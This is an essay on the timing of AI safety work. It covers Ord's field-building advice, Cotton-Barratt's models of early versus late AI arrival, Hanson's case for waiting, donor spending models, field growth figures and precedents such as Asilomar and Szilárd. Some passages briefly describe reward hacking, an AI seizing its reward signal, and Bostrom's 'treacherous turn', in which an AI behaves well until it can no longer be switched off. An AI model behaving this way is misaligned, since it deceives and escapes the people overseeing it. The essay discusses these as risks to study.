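Bostrom gave related advice in the last chapter of *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter, he argued that a discovery makes information available earlier than it otherwise would have been, and that the discoverer deserves credit only for the value of having it sooner. If someone proves a theorem in 2015 that someone else would have proved in 2025, and nobody needs it until 2040, the world has gained very little. Bostrom quoted a colleague who said that a Fields Medal, a top mathematics prize, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important but didn't do it.

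Bostrom suggested leaving many questions in mathematics and philosophy to later people or machines, who would probably be better at answering them. He told Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that since his late teens he had thought of philosophy as having a deadline, and had preferred to work on questions where it might matter whether we get the answer now or in a few hundred years.

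This is Karnofsky's argument about better tools, applied to nearly everything except safety. We can safely leave a question to our successors if they will be better at answering it and nothing terrible happens while we wait. Karnofsky thought much of the theory of AI safety met both conditions. According to MIRI's summary of the October 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky replied that AI might develop so quickly that nobody would have time to use the tools once they were good enough.

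Bostrom agreed with Yudkowsky about the deadline, but his two main recommendations were strategic analysis, especially the search for ideas that could reverse a plan, and capacity building, such as creating a network of well-informed donors. He listed technical safety work after these, among other things that might be cost-effective. Ord's order of priorities was similar, but the two worked at the same institute, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between strangers.

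A member of the reading group found Ng's position fairly reasonable for technical work but saw a problem with waiting. We would notice Mars filling up, but we might not notice when safety research became possible, and by the time we did, it might be too late to finish it. The member suggested that sceptics say in advance which test result or expert opinion would make them start. Etzioni later tried to do this with a list of warning signs.

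### Research that more people cannot speed up

Serial depth is the only one of Ord's four reasons for starting early that applies directly to research on the danger itself. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI means friendly AI), published a year before Ord's essay, Yudkowsky (2013) called it the most likely reason for failure. He thought that people could build an unsafe AI by combining many pieces that different teams had made at the same time, while a safe one would need a series of insights, each of which depended on the last. Extra people and faster computers would then help the unsafe projects more. He concluded that slow economic growth might be good news because it could move the deadline from, say, 2035 to 2055, but he did not recommend slowing the economy on purpose.

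A later post, *A note about differential technological development*, illustrates the idea with a simple model in which making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Working on separate pieces, 180 researchers could do 900 of these in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If AGI is due in 2040, the 180 researchers can start as late as 2035, but someone has to start the four long pieces by 2015. If AGI then comes two years sooner than expected, the long pieces will be unfinished, and extra money can't speed them up.

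The 25-year figure is invented, and a realistic one is hard to estimate. Ord was less certain of serial depth than of the other effects he described, and the business examples he knew suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most. Readers of Yudkowsky's post were also doubtful. One pointed out that institutions such as peer review already let mathematicians share work that would otherwise proceed one step at a time, and that new areas of mathematics had developed quickly as a result. Christiano thought there was less than a 1% chance that all the claims behind the conclusion about economic growth were true.

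Katja Grace, who also wrote about the timing of safety work, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but thought growth had the opposite effect from the one he described. In *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013), she argued that a richer economy lets each person do more in a lifetime, so one researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel. She is right to the extent that growth speeds up thinking or leaves more time for it, but some of her examples, such as more efficient coffee lids, would not help anyone reach a difficult insight much sooner.

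AI may now change how much of the work has to be done in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the means of dividing and coordinating it, and gives Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example of such means. AI could also speed up work that must still be done in sequence, for example by finishing a step in an hour instead of a month.

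In 2013 there was also disagreement about who could take the first steps. Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to make a problem so precise that it was 50% or 80% solved before anyone else could take it on. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in English was enough, because academics know how to formalise a problem once they understand it. If Yudkowsky was right, a few people had to do a long stretch of work before a larger field could help. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Amodei and Steinhardt helped to write in 2016, was mostly in plain English, and other researchers took up several of its problems, so at least some problems probably didn't need that long stretch of work first.

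### A theorem and an experiment

A theorem that holds for every possible AI will stay true whatever people build, so nearsightedness seems not to matter. The theorem may still not be useful, as logical induction showed. There is little benefit in proving even a useful theorem early if nobody needs it for 20 years. Proofs are also unusually safe to leave to better tools, because people can check them without trusting whoever or whatever produced them. An early proof is worth having mainly if further steps depend on it or if it attracts good people to the subject.

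Computer security offers better precedents for early theory. MIRI pointed out in August 2014 that researchers had studied covert channels, hidden routes by which a program can leak information, decades before anyone saw one in the wild. It also mentioned post-quantum cryptography, the design of codes that a future quantum computer could not break. Cryptographers had an advantage over MIRI because the mathematician Peter Shor had shown in 1994 how such a machine would break the codes then in use. They could see the danger clearly long in advance, so the nearsightedness of early work depends on more than how many years ahead it is done. MIRI had no such description of a future AGI, and it claimed only that people should not rule out similar success before trying.

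The opposite case is an experiment that researchers can run only on existing systems, such as a test of how a 2016 game-playing program cheats. By Ord's reasoning, it seems better to wait, since the program will be out of date in a few years and researchers could then run a more relevant test. But the experiment can have benefits that outlast the program. It may show that a failure people had only imagined actually happens, which helps with course setting. Researchers also learn how to run such tests, and students see a subject in which they can publish.

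The result of an early experiment sometimes remains useful after the system it was run on is obsolete. The 2017 method of learning from people's preferences carried over to chatbots because it needed only a person who could compare two pieces of behaviour. An early experiment is more likely to keep its value if it tests a method or a kind of failure that does not depend on the details of one machine.

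### What Ord's advice would have cost

Ord took his 25 to 35 years from the survey medians of 2040 and 2050. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he gave 2038 as his own median for transformative AI. He loosely defined this as AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. That median is 24 years after his 2014 essay, so by his later estimate his plan was only slightly too slow. But his range was very wide, and he had added a note to the 2014 essay about hedging against an early arrival.

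Following the advice about growth would have done little harm even if AI had come much sooner. At 17% growth a year, an hour of recruiting in 2014 becomes about 40 hours by 2038 and about nine by 2028. In January 2026 a moderator of the Effective Altruism Forum revived the essay and asked whether the movement should have invested more in its own growth over the past decade and less in research. One commenter thought it should have, because the movement still lacked the talent and power needed to solve large problems and had several times drawn people and money away from work that was helping it grow.

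Delaying research was the riskier part of Ord's timetable. Someone who followed it strictly would have turned to specific technical problems in about 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Most of MIRI's theory could have waited that long with little loss. Ord's exceptions would probably have allowed *Concrete Problems* and the work on preferences, since both drew in mainstream researchers. But the delay would have seriously harmed work on any problem that had to be solved in a long sequence of steps. Research that needed 25 years of such steps would not have been complete until 2049, 11 years after Ord's median, while research that needed five would have been ready by 2029.

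## Weighing an unlikely early arrival against a likely late one

Ord's timetable works best if AI arrives roughly when people expect it. If it comes much sooner, many of the new recruits will still be students and the technical work will hardly have begun. In 2015 most experts thought such an early arrival unlikely, but Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that planning for the likely case could be a mistake.

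Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Ord, accepted most of Ord's reasoning. But he pointed out that many people, including some not yet born, would have the chance to work on the dangers of AI that arrived in 2060. Only people who were already working, or soon would be, could do anything about AI that arrived in 2025. With so few people working on the early case, each extra year of work on it might make a bigger difference, perhaps big enough to outweigh the lower probability of early arrival.

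### Why scarce work counts for more

Cotton-Barratt compared two cases. In S, for "soon", human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015. In L, for "later", it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. He left out anything later still, because work done in 2015 would probably matter less then. The value of one extra unit of work on either case is

v = p × m

where p is the probability that people will face that case and m is the probability that the extra unit of work will solve it.

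Estimating m was hard because nobody knew how difficult AI safety was, even to within a factor of ten. In an earlier post, Cotton-Barratt suggested treating each order of magnitude of difficulty as about equally likely. Suppose the problem will take somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. It is then as likely to take 10 to 100 as it is to take 100 to 1,000, and every tenfold increase in effort adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. After z researcher-years, that chance is

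ln(z / x) / ln(y / x)

where x is the least the problem could plausibly take and y is the most. In this example, one more researcher-year adds about 0.1 percentage points if people will do 100 without it, but only about 0.01 if they will do 1,000.

So m is proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work that people will have done on the case by the time they need a solution. Work done far in advance also suffers from nearsightedness, so Cotton-Barratt multiplied by n, the relevance of work done now. With m proportional to n/r, the comparison becomes

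v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

The r terms are the other way up because work is worth less when there is more of it.

Cotton-Barratt collected guesses for these ratios from researchers at the institute. The median guesses were that S was 0.22 times as likely as L, that work done in 2015 would be 1.5 times as relevant to S, and that L would receive ten times as much work in total. This gives

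0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3

so an extra hour on the early case was worth about three times as much as an hour on the late one, although late arrival was more than four times as likely. If the other two guesses were right, late arrival would have to be more than 15 times as likely before the late case deserved the hour.

### When work brings in more work

This calculation assumes that work done now has no effect on how much other people do later. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, the total work on each case instead grows exponentially, in proportion to the work already done. Adding 1% to the total now therefore leaves it 1% higher at every later date. If success rises with the logarithm of effort, that extra 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the deadline is 2030 or 2080.

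The question is then how easily one person can add 1%, which depends on h, the work people have already done:

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)]

The median guess was that people had done three times as much work on the late case, which gives 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66. Work on the late case is then about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early case.

The results depend heavily on whose guesses go into them:

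| | Lowest guess | Median | Highest guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L), relative likelihood | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| n(S)/n(L), relative relevance | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| r(L)/r(S), total work by the deadline | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| h(L)/h(S), work done so far | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| First model's result | 0.12 | 3.3 | 153 |
| Second model's result | 0.17 | 0.66 | 17 |

The first model favours the late case by about eight to one if all the lowest guesses are used, and the early case by about 150 to one if all the highest are used. Eight people guessed the relative likelihood after a discussion, and five guessed each of the other ratios without one. Cotton-Barratt admitted that replacing one person's guesses with another's might reverse the conclusion. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. He concluded only that neither case was thousands of times more important than the other, so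 people should work on both, and that the early case might be getting too little attention.

He also thought the two cases called for different kinds of work. People preparing for late arrival should concentrate on attracting others, as Ord had advised. People preparing for early arrival might have to guess what kind of AI it would be and solve the problem for that kind alone, because they would have no time to find a solution for every kind. This is nearly the opposite of MIRI's plan to find mathematics that would hold for any advanced AI.

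The logarithmic assumption may overstate the value of preparing for an early arrival. Cotton-Barratt noted in his post that it fails when a problem includes a long task known to be unavoidable. If AI safety needs at least 1,000 researcher-years of such work, and people will do only 300 before an early arrival, one more researcher-year achieves nothing. A similar problem arises when many steps must be done in order, since an early deadline may be impossible to meet however many people help.

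### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had debated AI risk with Yudkowsky on a blog they shared. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he gave two general reasons to put off work on a problem. People will know more about it later, and if they save their resources, they will have more to spend on it. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and he compared building a safety field so early to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war.

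He accepted one exception. *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, an August 2017 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, discusses a scenario in which a small team's AI improves so fast that within hours to months it becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Nobody could do much once this "foom" had started, so any safety work would have to be done beforehand. Hanson thought the scenario unlikely because most progress consists of many small improvements. Among other evidence, he cited the best steam locomotives, which had improved fairly smoothly since about 1800.

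Without a foom, Hanson expected the ordinary restraints of law, competition, social norms and politics to work. Firms and governments are already more powerful than any individual, and in his view they mostly stay under control. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (June 2022) gives the example of a taxi company that uses an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the company would soon notice and replace it. He argued that other people needn't worry much about a firm losing control of its AI, especially if the firm had insurance to pay for any damage.

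In Cotton-Barratt's terms, Hanson thought p(S) was tiny and that warning signs would bring in plenty of workers even if AI came early. He also argued for saving, which the formula leaves out because it compares only two ways of working now. A donor who invested money at 7% in 2015 would have nearly four times as much by 2035. Spending that on the late case would do slightly more good than spending the original sum on the early case, which the first model favors by a factor of 3.3, even before counting what people had learned in the meantime. Using the median guesses, Hanson's advice to wait was therefore reasonable for money.

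Saving resources for later was less reasonable for people than for money. Wei Dai replied to Hanson in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. In the discussion below the post, Dai pointed out that keeping researchers off safety work today does not produce more researchers later. Dai also expected plenty of money to be available once the warning signs were clear, so a donor's savings would add little. Hanson answered that solving problems is mostly a matter of total resources, not time. Another commenter compared AI safety to inventing general relativity, saying that 50 mediocre physicists could not have done it as easily as one Einstein, and that 50 Einsteins would not have done it 50 times as fast.

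Dai's post also gave reasons for urgency that don't depend on foom. An AI with goals that match what people want may cost more to design and run than one without them. If companies release the cheaper kind first, the safe kind may never catch up. AIs might also take over the economy at a pace that seemed slow to them but left people little time to react. These are good objections to the idea that gradual change is safe, but they don't show that work in 2017 would have helped more than work in 2027.

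Hanson has been partly right about how AI would develop. Several companies now sell models of similar ability, which improve every few months. But he had thought other people needn't worry much about one company's failure of control, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a clear example of such a failure harming another company. His timeline also looks much too long. In the exchange with Dai, he called a 15% chance of human labour becoming obsolete within ten years, and 35% within 20, a crazy extreme prediction. Neither period has ended, but few people who follow AI closely would call those numbers crazy today.

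The warning signs brought in more people, though not very many. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. The technical side had grown by about 21% a year since 2010, roughly as Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes. But growth on the non-technical side sped up around 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests AI itself drew in many of the newcomers. If so, early recruiting mattered less than the second model implies.

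### How fast to spend

Later authors included saving in their models. Michael Dickens, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, modeled donors deciding once a decade how much of their money to spend on safety research and how much to invest. If they expect AGI in about ten years, they do best to spend 5% of their money a year in the first decade. If they expect it in about 2050, their spending should peak at 3% a year, and if they expect it in a hundred years, they should spend nothing for the first fifty.

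Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a more detailed model for the Center on Long-Term Risk in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. In it, a single donor divides money each year between research, influence over AI developers and savings. Research slowly goes out of date, and influence fades faster. The chance of a good outcome rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

They concluded that donors should spend at least 5% of their money a year, and in some cases up to 35%, whereas the actual rate was at most 3%. The highest rate was for a hard problem with AGI expected around 2030. If the problem was hard but AGI was not expected until about 2050, the best rate was among the lowest, because donors could save until they had enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

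Much of the gap between the two models comes from how they value money left over when AGI arrives. Dickens's donors want to have some for other good causes, and in an earlier version without that preference, they spent far more each decade. Cook and Corlouer's donor cares only about making AGI go well, so leftover money is worth nothing. Someone who gives to several causes should therefore probably spend less than Cook and Corlouer advise.

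Their model's roughly 40 inputs were also guesses. Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". They thought the model's biggest weakness was its poor treatment of research that other people would do anyway. They estimated that the effective altruism movement had about $32 billion, of which $17 billion was the fortune of the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried. His company, FTX, collapsed less than three weeks after they published. Without his money, the total would have grown by about 6% a year since 2015, instead of the 20% or so they had assumed. By their own tests, slower growth lowers the best rate of spending but still leaves it above what donors were spending. The collapse also weakens Hanson's argument, because the gains from waiting depend on the savings still being there.

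Dickens later applied his model to workers instead of money. He assumed that the field had 1% of the workers it needed, that recruiting would increase its numbers by 20% a year, and that AGI would most likely arrive around 2050. The best plan was then to do nothing but recruit until 2050. This is an extreme version of Ord's 2014 advice. Following it means not preparing for early AGI, because the field would be too small to succeed in that case anyway.

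### Planning for a wide range of dates

When Ord published *Broad Timelines* in March 2026, he thought governments and universities were still doing too little to prepare for an early arrival, but that people already working on AI risk might now be doing too much. He thought they were hedging strongly against this possibility, and that some might simply be betting that AI would come soon.

Ord gave an 80% chance that transformative AI would arrive in three to 100 years. Because that range is so wide, he argued, people should not drop every project that takes years to have an effect. A book, for example, needs about five years to have much effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would have without that deadline. He had once decided there was no time to write another book, but now thought he had given that argument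 too much weight.

Ord included Cotton-Barratt's point that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and he thought this sometimes matters more than the chance that a slow project will finish too late. He guessed that after allowing for both effects, an option that otherwise looks best but takes five to ten years to produce results would still be best about half the time.

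Cotton-Barratt had treated an averted catastrophe as equally valuable whenever AI arrived, but that January two researchers at Forethought wrote that the future might go better if society had longer to prepare. They compared three dates for AI that can do all AI research itself: 2027, 2035 and 2045. Both guessed that, if AI did not take over, the future would be worth most with the 2035 date. One thought it would be worth 29% more than with 2027, and the other 54% more. They thought it would be worth less with 2045 than with 2035, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments such as China's to have more influence by then. They admitted that they might have reached a different answer on another day. For work on preventing a takeover, they recommended that experienced researchers who could start at once prepare for the earliest date, and that donors prepare for something closer to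 2035. Dai and Hanson's exchange also suggests that waiting makes more sense for money than for people.

### Hedges that look wasted

Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would neglect the early case regardless of what the models showed, because they hate being wrong and looking silly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI comes soon. In most of the other 99%, people will look back with a better understanding of AI and conclude that the chance was practically zero. Cotton-Barratt wrote that it is hard to ask someone to spend 20 years on work that will very likely look like a waste of time in hindsight. Families who drive inland before a hurricane can look foolish in the same way if it turns out to sea, although they were right to leave.

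Warnings that seem false can also harm other people. Hanson worried that the public would treat concern about AI as scaremongering and ignore it when the problem became acute. Ord had a similar fear about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress that many news outlets reported as a precise prediction. Cotton-Barratt thought the risk was manageable as long as people working on early arrival did not sound confident that it would happen.

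His "soon" period ends in 2035, nine years from now. On Scott Alexander's figures, AGI is slightly more likely than not to arrive by then, which would raise the first ratio from 0.22 to at least 1. If the other medians stay the same, the first model's result rises to 15 and the second's to 3, so both now favour the early case. At least one of the researchers Cotton-Barratt asked had already thought early arrival more likely than late, with a ratio of 1.7.

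This does not prove that the median of 0.22 was a bad estimate in 2015, just as a hurricane's landfall doesn't prove that forecasters were wrong to give it one chance in five. By the same figures, there is still almost an even chance that 2035 will pass without AGI. If that happens, people who hurried to prepare may look foolish, even if they were right to hurry.

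## Building a research field before its problems are clear

Whether AI arrives early or late, preparing for it takes researchers, and in 2012 hardly anybody worked on its dangers. Field-building means spending on people, institutions and credibility so that researchers can do more and better work later. A donor might pay for a doctorate, run a summer school or persuade a famous professor to speak at a conference. None of this requires anybody to know what the safety problems will turn out to be, which is why Ord preferred growth to early research. The case for field-building has three premises:

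1. Researchers take years to train and a new subject takes years to become respectable, so nobody can buy either in a hurry.
2. People and institutions can switch to a different problem once they see the danger more clearly.
3. A small field grows fastest at the start, so early recruits bring in many more people than late ones.

A town can build a medical school without knowing which diseases its people will have in 20 years, because it knows that doctors mostly help their patients. The founders of AI safety, by contrast, had to hope that there would be useful work for their recruits, and that the recruits would do it instead of building more powerful AI.

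### Scott Alexander's case for starting in 2015

Scott Alexander argued for starting at once in "No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work", an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He claimed that people will build human-level AI unless they destroy themselves first, that later AI will far surpass us, that our survival will then depend on its goals, that useful research on those goals is possible now, and that it would be unwise to wait until the need is obvious. He was more than 95% sure of each of the first three claims but only about 50% sure of the last two. If he meant 50% for each, he gave all five together a 21% to 25% chance of being true.

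His readers mostly accepted that the danger was real and doubted that anyone could do anything about it yet. They compared it to computer hacking. If Alan Turing had tried to prevent hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies couldn't read them. Alexander replied that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much for one fight as the world had ever spent on AI risk. This shows how cheap the work would be, but not that it would help. For that he described three problems that he thought people could already study:

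- Wireheading is what people do when surgeons put an electrode in certain reward centres of the brain. They press the button thousands of times an hour and lose interest in everything else. A program that learns from reward might similarly seize control of the reward itself.
- In Pascal's Wager, a tiny chance of hell is enough reason to believe in God. An AI that reasoned this way would give in to Pascal's mugging.
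- An AI may follow an order literally. If someone tells it to bring peace to the world, the quickest way is to kill everyone.

Alexander argued that these problems affect whole classes of minds, such as anything that learns from reward, so researchers could study them without knowing how future AI would work. They could ask, for example, why people can understand wireheading without wanting an electrode. He was right about wireheading, as later cases of reward hacking showed, but overly literal obedience has been less of a problem than he expected. Researchers still don't know what an AI should do when people's values conflict. Nobody has yet needed a general solution to Pascal's Wager, because people who trick language models mostly use other methods.

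He also had three answers to people who would rather wait. First, testing might mislead us. Evolution never gave animals a defence against heroin, because until recently no animal was clever enough to make it. An AI might likewise behave well while people could switch it off and change once they couldn't, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". Second, a sudden jump in ability would leave no time for testing. Third, hard problems take longer than people expect. Philosophers had worked on Pascal's Wager for 345 years, and in 1956 a group of leading AI researchers gave themselves two months to teach computers to understand human language.

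The fear that AI would advance in a sudden jump has weakened, since it has improved in many steps. The worry about misleading tests is still serious. The argument for starting early on slow problems is weaker than it looks, because if 345 years were not enough to resolve Pascal's Wager, another 25 might not help much.

Alexander ended the essay by saying that, after Musk's $10 million gift, lack of money was probably no longer the main obstacle. He thought the subject needed intelligent people in philosophy, AI, mathematics and neuroscience who would work on it and encourage their colleagues to take it seriously. Building up a group of researchers is also a better answer to the Turing comparison. Turing's advice about punch cards would have been useless by 1980, but ten students who had spent years thinking about how to keep secrets in a machine could have moved on to passwords and networks.

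### Recombinant DNA and the atomic bomb

Katja Grace, then a research assistant at MIRI, looked for past cases in which people had successfully prepared for a distant danger. She asked Berger at GiveWell why AI safety work looked unpromising to him, and listed six features. The danger is new, few leading scientists worry about it, and the prediction behind it is complicated. The response is useful only if the danger is real, people get little feedback on whether it works, and they start at least fifteen years ahead. If no project with these features had ever succeeded, that would be a reason for pessimism about AI safety.

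*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) examines an event that people often cite as a success. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford combined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer with DNA from a common gut bacterium. The next step was to put the result back into the bacteria, but another scientist, Bob Pollack, objected, and Berg stopped. A year later, new methods made such experiments easy. A committee led by Berg called for a voluntary halt to some of them in July 1974, and every laboratory complied. In February 1975 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with safety guidelines, which the main American funder of medical research adopted.

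She also studied Szilárd, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her findings. He patented the idea in 1934, 11 years before the bomb, and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep secret after the War Office had refused it. It is not clear whether he wanted to hide the idea or interest the military, but he did neither. After other scientists discovered fission in late 1938, he persuaded many physicists and journal editors to hold back sensitive results. This effort largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases, and several powers started weapons programmes as a result. Szilárd probably slowed the German project a little, but it was far behind the American one for other reasons.

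AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) compared Szilárd's efforts with the same six features and called the patent a reasonably good example.

| Feature of AI safety work | Asilomar conference | Szilárd's patent |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of danger | Partly, since the organisms were new but known precautions applied | Yes |
| Few leading scientists worried | No, leading scientists ran it | Yes, for at least five years |
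| Complicated prediction | Yes | Yes, as nobody had discovered fission |
| Response useful only if the danger is real | Mostly, though it improved laboratory safety | Mostly |
| Little feedback | Yes | Yes |
| Started 15 years or more ahead | No | Perhaps, as Szilárd's own forecast is unknown |

The Asilomar conference is a poor precedent for starting early. Grace found that the risks it addressed were "overwhelmingly immediate", and one of its organisers, David Baltimore, recalled little discussion of dangers more than five years away. She also found no sign that anybody had foreseen the technology many years before, so the scientists managed without earlier safety researchers. We also cannot judge from the outcome whether their rules would have worked, because the feared dangers turned out to be almost non-existent.

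But these scientists already had the credibility that field-builders in AI were trying to win, and it helped persuade others to accept the halt they asked for. Baltimore won a Nobel Prize later in 1975, and Berg and another organiser, Sydney Brenner, won theirs afterwards. The astronomer Martin Rees suspected that the field's small size also helped, and Berg thought scientists should find common cause with the public before companies got involved. Both are reasons to settle safety questions early in a technology's development, even if nobody has studied them in advance.

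Szilárd's case is closer to AI safety and more discouraging. He was right about the bomb very early but had little effect on how it turned out. He had few allies at first, which could be a reason to build a field, but a single refusal undid much of his campaign for secrecy, and a larger group would have faced the same difficulty. Ord (2022) advised readers to treat the history of the bomb as a traveller's account of a nearby land, not as a map. Nobody in either case set out to train researchers for a future problem, so the two histories offer evidence on whether acting early works but little evidence on field-building.

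### How fast the field grew

There is no official list of AI safety researchers, so estimates of the field's size depend on whom they include. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and left out ordinary computer science that might help, such as software verification. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by McAleese, uses a broader definition that includes AI policy and many university groups.

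| Year | People | Money per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Four full-time staff at the Singularity Institute, and a few others | About $0.5 million at the Singularity Institute |
| 2014 | No count | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | 30 to 50 | $3.3 million |
| 2016 | No reliable count | $6.6 million |
| 2020 | Up to about 150 on technical work | No comparable figure |
| 2022 | About 400 | No comparable figure |
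| 2025 | About 1,100 | $351 million from Coefficient Giving alone |

The count for 2025 consists of about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. McAleese estimated each organisation's size from its website, its staff's LinkedIn profiles and its publications. For earlier years, McAleese assumed that each organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025, so all 30 of DeepMind's safety researchers are counted from 2010. This gave a figure of about 50 for 2015. A reader who remembered the period thought there had been at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. The 2020 figure has the same fault, because it adds up the listed organisations that existed by then at their 2025 sizes. Another reader noticed that McAleese's new estimates for past years were consistently higher than the old ones, and suggested that the latest count might be too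 low by 50% to 100%.

These doubts affect the estimated growth rate. If the field had only 30 people in 2015, it grew by about 35% a year, rather than McAleese's 21%, to reach 600 technical researchers in 2025. The premise that a small field grows fastest at the start fits spending better than it fits the number of researchers. Spending nearly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016, partly because companies paid much higher salaries than charities did. The number of researchers rose slowly until about 2020 and much faster afterwards.

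Money has also grown much faster than the number of people. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to one new policy centre in Washington, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. That was nearly five times what AI Impacts had counted for the whole field from 2014 to 2016. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025 and is allocating about $1 billion in 2026 to catastrophic risks, including some unrelated to AI. The 2015 and 2025 figures cover different things, but a rough comparison gives a hundredfold increase in money and a 20- to 40-fold increase in people. Alexander seems to have been right that people would be scarcer than money.

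Some of the people who joined early now lead the work. Steinhardt, a graduate student when he argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, has a research group at Berkeley and co-founded Transluce, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, became a safety researcher at DeepMind. Owain Evans, who worked at Bostrom's institute, leads a group called Truthful AI, and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. These are hand-picked successes, and some might have come to the subject anyway. But the people who competed against Anthropic's agents in 2026 averaged only two and a half years in the field, so training takes less time than field-builders feared, at least when newcomers can learn from experienced people.

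People have also been easier to redirect than institutions. Christiano moved from abstract theory to methods for learning people's preferences, but MIRI's main agenda placed little emphasis on deep learning. MIRI was still the largest safety research group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows, while DeepMind had three or four safety researchers, several of whom had just arrived. AI Impacts noted that key researchers had left MIRI, Bostrom's institute and the Future of Life Institute for DeepMind and OpenAI. Their switch to the systems that mattered fits the case for field-building, but they now worked for companies trying to build human-level AI.

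### Whether advocates helped to build what they feared

The advocates had links with the leading AI companies from the companies' earliest days. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel, a donor to the Singularity Institute, whose firm became one of DeepMind's first investors. Tallinn also invested. Musk founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others in December 2015, and Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million in 2017. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Bankman-Fried's companies led the second. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

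In the 2026 essay *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj argued that people who took AI risk seriously may have done more harm than those who dismissed it. The essay was a reply to a journalist who regretted having dismissed the risk in 2015 because it sounded weird. Christiano and Amodei helped invent the method of learning from people's preferences as a safety technique, and it turned out to be essential for making useful chatbots. A small group of effective altruists also worked out early how reliably language models improve with size, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one.

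According to the journalist Karen Hao, whom henryaj quotes, Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer for OpenAI's next language model. Many colleagues doubted this would work or wanted to scale up gradually. Chinese companies then followed, and by 2026 one had released a free model nearly as good as one of Anthropic's best. Henryaj compares this to Szilárd, who first tried to keep the chain reaction secret and later urged the American government to build a bomb, and suggests that safety advocates should have started with secrecy.

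Henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway. The links show that advocates influenced who built advanced AI, when they started and perhaps what they built. Showing that advocates caused the race would require knowing what others would have done without them, which probably differs from company to company.

The case is strongest for DeepMind, because few investors in 2010 would have funded a company that set out to build general intelligence. Yet Hassabis and Legg wanted to build it before they met Thiel, so the introduction at most made it easier. Advocates' money mattered less at OpenAI, where their $30 million was small beside the $1 billion Microsoft invested in 2019. Their ideas may have mattered more, since Musk and Altman presented the company as a safer way to develop a dangerous technology. Another advocate, Alexander (2015), raised worries about that plan within days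 of the launch in *Should AI Be Open?*, using a story about people who take H. G. Wells's fictional atomic bombs seriously decades too early.

The claim that nobody else would have spent millions on large language models is doubtful. Google, where the transformer came from, trained a language model with 11 billion parameters in 2019, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Researchers at Baidu had reported in 2017 that the performance of such models improves predictably with size. Other companies would probably have reached the same point, though perhaps some years later. Anthropic was privately testing an early version of its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT appeared, so OpenAI, not Anthropic, set off the public race.

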